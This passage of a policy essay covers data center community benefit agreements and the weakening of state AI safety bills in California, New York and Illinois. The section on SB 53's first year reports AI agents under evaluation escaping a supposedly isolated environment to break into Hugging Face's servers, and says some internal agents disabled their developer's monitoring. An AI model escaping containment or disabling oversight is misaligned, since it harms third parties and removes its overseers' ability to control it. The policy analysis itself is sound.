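The industry also speaks through groups with local-sounding names. Virginia Connects spent about $700,000 in fiscal 2024 on mailers, text messages and other publicity for data centers. Its tax filing lists Josh Levi as its principal officer, and he also heads the Data Center Coalition, the industry's lobbying group. Texas, Indiana, Pennsylvania and Oregon have similar "Connects" groups, and Ohio and Georgia have "Connected" ones. Jackson and Totoni found that the groups' websites shared an advertising ID. Levi told them the network is a coalition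 that educates communities about the benefits of data centers. The network openly favors data centers, so whether it counts as a front group depends on how clearly its mailers identify who is paying.

Some cases are less ambiguous. Fauquier Forward, a Virginia group that promotes data centers as a source of tax revenue, listed a co-founder of a data center company as its contact. MODATA, a Missouri group, quoted a county executive in an advertisement, but he said he had never heard of it. These efforts seem to have persuaded few people. Fauquier Forward's dozens of videos drew little engagement, and an activist in Scranton wondered whether the Pennsylvania group's ads were really meant for politicians.

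Data center developers have also promised to pay their fair share of energy, water and grid costs under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House brokered. *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (Salo, 2026), an essay by a consultant who wants faster construction, reports that the governors of Montana, Wyoming and Missouri had joined by July 2026. In June, members of Congress had introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to make large users pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. The pledge looks like self-regulation meant to forestall legislation, though the White House's role makes the companies' motives harder to judge.

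"Fair share" is also more open to argument than a utility rule. Ohio regulators require large new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This makes other customers less likely to be left paying for unneeded power lines if a data center closes early.

### Whether states have overridden local refusals

A few states have overridden local governments on data centers, but far fewer than overrode cities on smoking or ride-hailing. West Virginia took authority over data centers away from local governments in 2025. In Texas, Hood County dropped a proposed moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action, which had much the same effect without a new law. In Maryland, the state's highest court blocked a Frederick County referendum on a 2,614-acre data center zone, ruling that zoning isn't subject to referendum and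 that the question was unclear.

Other states are moving the opposite way. South Dakota passed a law to protect local control. Of the 12 state measures that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed, two impose or propose a statewide moratorium and the other ten mostly deal with who pays for power and water.

The federal government doesn't appear to have overridden local zoning for data centers. The Trump administration has promised faster environmental reviews, and the president said communities that refuse data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor," according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). But in an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters called data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to DCD's *NBC exit poll*. That figure may be inflated, since people tend to say an issue matters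 when a pollster asks about it, but even a much lower one would make state and federal politicians wary of overruling towns.

### How a benefit agreement works

When secrecy and publicity don't win approval for a project, a developer can offer a community benefit agreement to a local government, a coalition of residents' groups or both. In return, the community might write to state regulators in favor of the project or agree not to sue. Unlike an ordinance, which covers every data center and goes through public comment, the contract covers one project and the parties can negotiate it in private.

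Very few of these contracts were public until the Federation of American Scientists looked for them. It found the first eight through news stories and public records requests, according to its *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. Its later comparison, in *Before Breaking Ground*, covers ten. All ten are with local governments, and only Lancaster's is called a community benefit agreement. The terms below come from that comparison, except for Lancaster's total.

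| Place | Payments to the community | Tax break | If the site changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20.25 million | none | buyer must first take on the obligations |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | 70% rebate for 20 years, about $529 million | city must consent, with exceptions |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | 75–100% off equipment taxes for 25 years | city must consent, with exceptions |
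| Warrenton, Missouri | about $79 million | 75% off most equipment taxes for 15–20 years | developer may pass the lease to the site's user |
| Frederick County, Maryland | over $110 million | none | county must approve, and duties bind later owners |
| St. Louis, Missouri | almost $16 million | none | nothing listed |
| Marysville, Ohio | about $1.2 million a year | no property tax on new buildings for 15 years | free transfer to a buyer, and the developer is released |
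| El Paso, Texas | none listed | 80% rebate, up to $550 million with the county's share | developer need only give notice |
| DeKalb, Illinois | none listed | half off the city's electricity tax for 20 years | free transfer to successors |
| Pima County, Arizona | at the developer's discretion | none | free transfer to the developer's own subsidiaries |

Nine of the ten contracts deal with taxes, but only six mention water and five mention noise. The payments can also be small next to the tax break, though whether a town gains overall depends on whether the company would have come without it. Cedar Rapids expects the project to generate up to $1 billion in property tax, of which it will return about $529 million. If the company would have gone elsewhere without the rebate, the city gains about $489 million, counting the $471 million it keeps and the $18 million fund. If the company would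 have come anyway, the city loses about $511 million, because it gave up $529 million in exchange for $18 million. The rebate therefore makes sense only if the odds that it brought the company to the city were at least slightly better than even, and the cost of serving the site would raise that threshold. The city can't observe those odds, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate them.

Usually only the parties that signed an agreement can enforce it, so the city can sue a developer that breaks a promise to it, but residents who didn't sign can't. Most agreements first give the developer time to fix the problem, from 15 days in DeKalb to 90 in Marysville. After that, the remedies differ widely. Pima County can't ask a court to order the developer to do what it promised, and it must take disputes over renewable energy to non-binding mediation. El Paso can simply cut the tax grant if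 the developer misses its target of 50 jobs.

Some agreements restrict the local government more than the developer. DeKalb's agreement exempts the project from later ordinances unless the developer chooses to accept them. In Frederick County, any new zoning or regulation that undermines the developer's ability to build counts as a breach by the county. A council that signs such a clause gives up part of its power to respond if the data center is louder or uses more water than promised.

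### Lancaster, clause by clause

Lancaster signed a 20-year community benefit agreement in late 2025 with three developers, who plan three data centers on two 75-acre campuses. One of the developers, Chirisa Technology Parks, had a $6 billion commitment from the cloud company CoreWeave. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* gives the fullest account.

- The developers pay $10 million to the city's clean energy fund and $10 million to a county community foundation, plus $250,000 that goes partly toward planning how to spend it all. They pay in installments, before construction and after the data centers start operating. A bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from a company worth at least $100 million secures the $20 million, so the city shouldn't have to chase a shell company for it. A small committee with no direct community representative decides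 how to spend the foundation's money.
- All electricity must be "derived from clean energy sources," but the developers can meet this by buying renewable energy credits, certificates that someone somewhere generated clean power. If they fail, the city can draw on a separate $10 million letter of credit, which shrinks by $2.5 million for each data center that complies. Columbia reads this as the developers' entire liability. The Federation of American Scientists describes penalties of up to $10 million per building, which would be considerably tougher.
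- Each campus may use no more than 20,000 gallons of city water a day, about as much as 65 households. This is probably the strongest clause, because anyone with access to the meter can check it.
- Neither campus may be louder than the existing background noise at certain neighboring properties. There is no decibel figure, and the limit seems to apply to each campus separately. A house that heard both at the limit, on top of the original background, would get nearly 5 decibels more than before. The city can make a noise complaint only once every two years.
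- On air pollution, the developers must fit emission controls to their generators and give the city copies of their permits. Most of this restates existing law.
- Buffers of 100 feet separate the campuses from streets, homes and parks.
- The developers must write a local hiring plan and make "good faith efforts" to meet its goals, but no minimum number of local workers applies. Columbia expects 300 permanent jobs, while the Federation of American Scientists found 150 in the agreement.
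- If the developers break a non-financial promise and don't fix it after notice, the city can ask a court to order compliance. Late payments incur interest, and the possible remedies include halting operations.
- Before selling a site, the developers must assign their obligations to the buyer.

Lancaster got all this without giving a tax break in the agreement, which is a better deal than most of the others got. It might have got more if it had negotiated earlier. By the time talks took place, officials had already issued zoning opinions and demolition had begun. The Federation of American Scientists blames the resulting loss of leverage for the agreement's lack of hiring targets and air monitoring. Lancaster Stands Up, a local group, said it received the text only two days before the council voted.

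### Project Jupiter and Festus

Project Jupiter is a very large data center that OpenAI and Oracle are developing in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Daisy Maldonado, a candidate for the county commission, told Jackson and Totoni that she first heard of it from a man who introduced himself as a community organizer and was recruiting people to speak in its favor. She later learned that he worked for BorderPlex Digital Assets, one of the companies involved. BorderPlex did not respond to Jackson and Totoni's questions. In the days before the commission voted on bonds for the project, company and county representatives held five community forums. After an angry first session, they had people write their questions on cards, but dropped the cards when people objected.

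The commission approved the bonds on September 19, 2025, after a packed, all-day meeting. The publicity continued, and by March 2026 a group called Elevate New Mexico was mailing residents a flyer about "a new day" for the state, with a return address in Virginia. A public relations firm, APCO Worldwide, had paid for at least some of the group's online ads. In April the state ethics commission sued to make the group register as a lobbyist.

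Festus, Missouri, signed a larger agreement than Lancaster's. The developers promise $3 million a year for five years, then $5 million a year for another five, plus $5 million for a fire station. They also pay for roads, water lines and sewers, and offer to buy homes within 1,000 feet. But the payments depend on a 25-year equipment tax break. The city code already imposed the agreement's noise limit of 60 decibels at a home's property line, and the developers have no continuing duty to report their water or power use.

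Residents remained opposed. They voted out four council members who supported the project and gathered enough signatures for a recall election against the mayor and the remaining officials, who kept the recall off the ballot. Residents also sued over transparency. As of August 2026, the project was still going ahead.

### Whether the agreements are worth signing

Brookings argues that binding, public agreements would make companies state their promises about jobs, taxes and water as numbers that residents can check. Cities could then sue or fine a company that fell short. Some agreements go beyond what local law requires. Frederick County's agreement limits the developer's noise to 55 decibels at the property boundary, although the zoning allows 70, and Lancaster's water limit has no obvious equivalent in a zoning code. A town that expects the data center to be built anyway is better off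 accepting such terms.

LeRoy objects that the harms are too large for a local contract to offset. Good Jobs First helped publish the first manual on these agreements 25 years ago, and he now worries that developers will use them to whitewash bad deals, as some stadium owners did with free tickets and T-shirts. He wants states to end the tax exemptions, ban confidentiality agreements and put data centers in their own electricity rate class before anyone discusses local benefits. His objection is strongest for power bills, because a payment to one town doesn't help customers elsewhere on the same grid.

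The argument about enforcement is harder to settle because the agreements are new. Columbia doubts that a small city can afford to litigate against some of the world's richest companies, and it points to vague wording throughout Lancaster's contract. In St. Louis, the developer need only make "reasonable efforts" to reach 50% renewable energy and must "endeavor" to buy credits if it falls short. Several people interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists didn't know of any data center that had closed, so promises to clean up a site after closure are untested. The most dependable clauses are probably those that don't require a lawsuit to enforce, such as ones that provide for payments already secured by a bank or a tax break that shrinks when the developer misses a target.

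### When companies pay, withdraw or press on

Companies seem to pay when they still need something from a local government whose officials are willing to negotiate. Delay is expensive for them. If a company has $6 billion tied up in a project and pays 8% a year for the money, each day of delay costs it about $1.3 million. At that rate, all of Lancaster's payments together equal the cost of about 15 days of delay. Delay costs less before construction, when the company has spent little, but the payments in these agreements still look small compared with what a long fight could cost. The town can ask for more before it grants approval than afterward.

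Withdrawal is less common than the Wal-Mart study would suggest. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that of the 16 cancellations Relae counted in the third quarter of 2026, local governments denied seven projects and blocked four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Most of these developers held on until officials stopped them, which fits the earlier guess that good sites are too scarce to give up easily. But the count leaves out projects dropped before they were announced. There may be more of those now, because developers can pay consultants to measure local hostility in advance and avoid the worst places, as Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* describes.

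Developers go ahead when they have the officials' votes, even if residents oppose the project, as happened in Festus, Doña Ana County and Henry County. A vote against a project doesn't always end it. Fortune (2026) reported that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began within weeks of such a vote. Developers elsewhere have started suing over refusals, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. No one has tracked a representative sample of projects from proposal to outcome, so these patterns rest on one quarter's cancellations and on fights bitter enough to make the news.

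## California and New York: from the vetoed bill of 2024 to the laws of 2025

AI companies can't avoid a California law as easily as a data center developer that loses in one county can try another, because most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in the state and all of them want customers there. So they have mostly tried to change the law's terms.

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote two safety bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. In New York, the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it to be more like SB 53.

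### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. A developer would have had to:

- write a safety plan before training a model, follow it and publish a redacted copy
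- be able to shut down the models it controlled
- take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and give the attorney general the full report on request, according to the bill digest on LegiPlex
- report safety incidents within 72 hours
- let employees and contractors report dangers without retaliation

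If a violation caused deaths, injuries or property damage, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favors stricter AI rules, compiled the companies' positions:

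- OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and could drive research abroad, which would harm national security.
- Google opposed it as a burden on developers and preferred federal rules.
- Meta opposed it because it considered the safety requirements too broad.
- Anthropic had concerns about the original text but later wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs."
- Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it, though he called it "a tough call."

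Anthropic had asked in July 2024 for amendments to remove a proposed state agency that would have issued guidance on frontier models. It also wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a disaster, with the quality of a company's safety plan helping to decide whether it had been careless. In August, Wiener replaced the proposed agency with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency, a change that Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* describes. He also limited the attorney general's power to seek fines before harm occurred, and replaced a requirement to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care".

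Anthropic therefore got much of what it wanted. Its final letter was more favorable than its first, though the company said it was still not certain about the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta continued to oppose it. Eight California members of Congress also intervened against the state bill, which Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls an unusual move. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill.

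In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller ones might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and he wanted rules better grounded in evidence. But he rejected the argument that California should leave regulation to the federal government, and he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe.

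CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, thanked Governor Newsom for the veto. Senator Wiener's office replied that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

The veto message doesn't explain SB 53 very well. Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only large models, but SB 53 didn't extend to smaller ones. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserved its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The biggest change from SB 1047 was in how much these companies had to do.

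### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI policy. In their final report of June 2025, they recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside checks on companies' safety claims. Wiener then expanded SB 53, which had begun as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing. His July version would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but he removed the requirement before the final vote in September.

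SB 53 also has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model and no special liability for disasters. It does have these duties:

- Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also give the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the National Law Review.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
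- They may not retaliate against certain employees who report dangers, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel.
- Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and they apply to a large developer that breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for them, under the penalty section that Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces.

California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. An engineer who works on something else and notices a problem may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this limit to late amendments.

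The law also bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic AI risk, according to the California Legislature's digest. Tobacco companies used the same device against city smoking bans, although no California city seems to have been planning an AI safety law of this kind.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final vote and said the bill would formalize practices that Anthropic and other frontier developers already followed. Google and Meta belonged to trade groups that opposed the bill. After it passed, Meta called it a step in the right direction but said it could still be improved. xAI, whose owner had supported the much tougher SB 1047, doesn't seem to have taken a public position on SB 53.

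OpenAI's position is harder to classify. In August 2025, it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI said this would spare companies from following overlapping sets of rules, which is a fair concern. But OpenAI had already signed the European code and had a federal testing agreement, so under its proposal the California law would have required almost nothing new of it.

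California granted a small part of this request. The Office of Emergency Services may let companies follow a federal incident-reporting standard if that standard is roughly as strict as the state's or stricter. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward harmonizing its rules with federal ones.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode. Encode, a small nonprofit, was one of the bill's sponsors. Calvin made the subpoena public in October and said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. In all, at least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas.

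OpenAI issued the subpoenas in a lawsuit Musk had brought over the company's conversion from nonprofit control. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was working with a competitor. He called this a routine part of litigation. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only asked for harmonized standards.

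Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate the bill's supporters. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

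Kwon's explanation accounts for some of this, since a group that files a brief in a lawsuit can expect questions about who paid for it. His explanation accounts less well for the request for messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's corporate structure, or for the subpoena to the Midas Project, which had not joined the case. The subpoenas could have burdened the critics whatever OpenAI intended, since a group with a handful of employees has to find lawyers and search its files. They did not stop the bill, and there is no good evidence that they changed its text.

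### The RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored it, and an industry-funded super PAC later opposed Bores's run for Congress. The bill would have required large developers to have a safety plan and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

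Two trade groups with ties to Google and Meta, Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked Hochul to veto the bill. The AI Alliance, which has ties to Meta, wrote to state leaders opposing it. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, criticized it as too broad and worried that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. Bores answered that the bill didn't apply to smaller companies.

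Hochul negotiated changes to the bill instead of vetoing it. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterward, and she opened the talks by proposing a text that was nearly a copy of SB 53. City & State (2025) called this a complete rewrite and reported that the legislators at first refused to accept it. They won some provisions back, and Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, and the resulting amendments on March 27, 2026.

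The final law drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It defines large developers by revenue instead of computing costs, as the earlier text did. It also keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The research on federal rulemaking suggests that companies will pay close attention to that office, because it will decide many of the details.

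It is less clear when the audit requirement was removed. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the 2026 amendment removed it from the original act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places the requirement in the bill as introduced but doesn't say when it was removed. If the legislature took it out before June 2025, Hochul's rewrite wasn't responsible.

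It is also unclear who asked Hochul for each change. The trade groups wanted a veto, and Hochul justified the rewrite as a way to give the country's leading technology states a common standard. A common standard benefits companies, and perhaps regulators, but New York could also have achieved one by persuading California to raise its own standard. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support after she signed the bill.

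### What went and what stayed

The table compares SB 1047 as vetoed with SB 53 as signed, and shows the RAISE Act before and after Hochul's rewrite.

| Duty | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act, as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act, final (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan or framework | yes, with a redacted copy published | yes, published | yes, with a redacted copy published | yes, published |
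| No release of unreasonably risky models | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ability to shut models down | yes | no | no | no |
| Annual outside audit | yes, from 2026 | no | sources differ | no |
| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | within 72 hours | within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | employees and contractors | employees in certain safety roles | no | no |
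| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both states kept the duties to write things down and publish them, but dropped those that could have stopped a release or brought an outsider into the company. They also cut the fines to very small amounts. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that SB 53 counts as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

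This pattern is consistent with industry pressure, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had all fought the stronger requirements. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying weakened SB 53. But we can't tell from timing alone how much of each change the companies caused. Newsom had already vetoed one bill, so even without lobbying, Wiener had good reason to write the next one so that the governor would sign it.

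### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

The most serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho, California officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. The public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

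The trouble was SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The Hugging Face hack might well have met that test. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* treats the case as evidence of wider gaps, because the public learned of other recent incidents only from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved.

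In August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and it wanted developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's proposed definition, which covers conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face hack, but probably not agents that disable the company's own monitoring, as OpenAI later said some of its internal agents had done.

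There is also a dispute about whether OpenAI has followed its own framework. In May 2026, the company published a document in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three for four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project, the watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed, says OpenAI then released three models without publishing any of the ratings. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). It pointed to the assessments it publishes under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says these don't cover loss of control.

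If a court agreed with the Midas Project, OpenAI could owe up to $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or up to $12 million if each missing rating did. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, and he doesn't appear to have sought or collected a penalty under SB 53 for the missing ratings.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Department of Justice) cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public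 about its safeguards, withheld information from investigators and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. It also said it had published detailed reports on the incidents and cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations, but the case suggests that an older, broader law can sometimes apply to conduct that a specialized one does not cover.

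### Improved or weakened?

Supporters of SB 53 can argue that criticism made it a better law. Nobody knew in 2024 which safety tests worked, so a law that required specific methods could have become outdated. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach on these grounds. Under this approach, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, the government checks their claims, and legislators learn enough to write stricter rules later. Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California government, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

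Some of the changes look like improvements. The revenue threshold spares startups the heaviest duties. The quarterly reports on internal use address a danger that mattered greatly in 2026, when models did damage before their developers had released them. SB 53 also became law, unlike SB 1047, which never protected anyone because it was vetoed.

Critics can answer that SB 53 mostly turned existing practice into law, and Anthropic said much the same when it endorsed the bill. The leading developers had promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and several had already done so. The law still matters because a company can now be fined for breaking a promise that used to be voluntary. But companies write their own frameworks, and a detailed one gives the attorney general more to enforce than a vague one, so the law gives developers a reason to commit to less. The dispute over OpenAI's missing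 ratings could make other companies more careful about what they promise.

Audits are the best test of whether expert criticism or industry pressure drove the changes, because the two conflicted on this issue. California's own experts had written that "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential", yet neither state's final law requires an audit. If expert criticism had driven the changes, some form of audit should have survived. A shortage of qualified auditors in 2025 would have been a reason to delay the requirement, not to drop it, and Wiener's July version had already delayed it until 2030. Illinois has since made audits mandatory.

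So the weakening explanation seems right for audits and probably for the size of the fines, but it is less convincing for the thresholds. The narrow definition of an incident clearly left the public worse informed in July 2026, but it isn't known whether any company asked for that wording. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is strong evidence of industry influence and a suggestive but incomplete case for capture. No internal company documents like those from the tobacco industry have come out about these bills.

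Newsom has since moved back toward the bill he vetoed. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend outside evaluations and a way to shut models down in an emergency. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) points out that SB 1047 had contained both in some form. Newsom had also signed two laws that year to set standards for outside evaluators, though *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) notes that they don't require companies to use one.

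The agencies' recommendations, published on November 18, go beyond SB 1047 in some respects. They include state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They would also let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they will accept third-party monitoring, which OpenAI opposed as a legal requirement in 2024.

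## Illinois: from a liability shield to mandatory audits

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI companies, which neither California nor New York ended up doing. The year had begun in Illinois with a bill that would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over the worst disasters their models might cause. OpenAI supported that bill in April and the audit bill in May.

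### The liability shield

A liability shield is a legal provision that protects a company from lawsuits over certain harms if it meets stated conditions. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, proposed one in February 2026 as SB 3444. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covers harms that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by doing something on its own that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable if:

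- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly
- it had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model
- it published a report on its risk assessments when it released the model

Lawsuits over accidents usually allege negligence, meaning carelessness rather than intent or recklessness. SB 3444 would have barred those lawsuits, but only for the largest disasters. For example, victims of an attack that injured 90 people could have sued a careless developer, but victims of one that injured 100 could not.

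The conditions were also easy to meet. A developer could skip the protocol and the report if it expected no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A company with a similar protocol of its own could qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both, and in 2025 it had asked Governor Newsom for similar treatment in California. SB 3444 was not really a safety rule, because no company had to publish anything unless it wanted the shield.

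*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who thought the standard was far too weak. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when its activities are highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible." OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

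Anthropic came out against the bill in April, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." It supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and report serious incidents. SB 3261 would also have made them liable for certain harms to children.

In May, OpenAI backed away from the shield. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because of its other contributions. But the safety protocol and the report were only conditions for the shield, so without the shield the bill would have done almost nothing. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the bill's official history, records no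 vote. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, when the deadline for action expired.

### What SB 315 requires

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also a Democrat, had introduced her own safety bill in February. The official summary of that bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), doesn't mention audits. In May she put a new version, which required audits, into SB 315, an older bill still pending.

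The origin of the audit requirement is uncertain. Representative Daniel Didech had already proposed third-party audits in a House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which had the same title as the Senate bill Anthropic supported. Didech later became SB 315's lead sponsor in the House.

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House by 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cunningham, who had sponsored the shield, signed on as a co-sponsor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report. As in California, the heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with over $500 million in revenue the year before. The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*,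 has these main terms:

- From 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.
- All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, and large ones must include summaries of their risk assessments.
- They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.
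- Large developers must normally send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.
- From 2027, they must register with the state and pay the cost of administering the law.
- From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year.
- Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

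Private citizens can't sue a company for violating the act. But the act preserves every remedy under existing law, so victims of a disaster could still sue for negligence. The two bills differ most on this point.

| | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | condition for getting the shield | legal duty for large developers |
| Outside audit | none required | every year from 2028 |
| Negligence suits over the largest disasters | barred if the developer met the conditions | still possible under existing law |
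| Fines | none stated | up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Federal substitute | a testing agreement with an agency | rules about as strict or stricter, including audits |

Most of SB 315 follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It repeats California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face hack would probably not have required a report in Illinois either. The Illinois law gives whistleblowers stronger protection because it also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, which covers employees outside safety roles.

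### What the auditor checks

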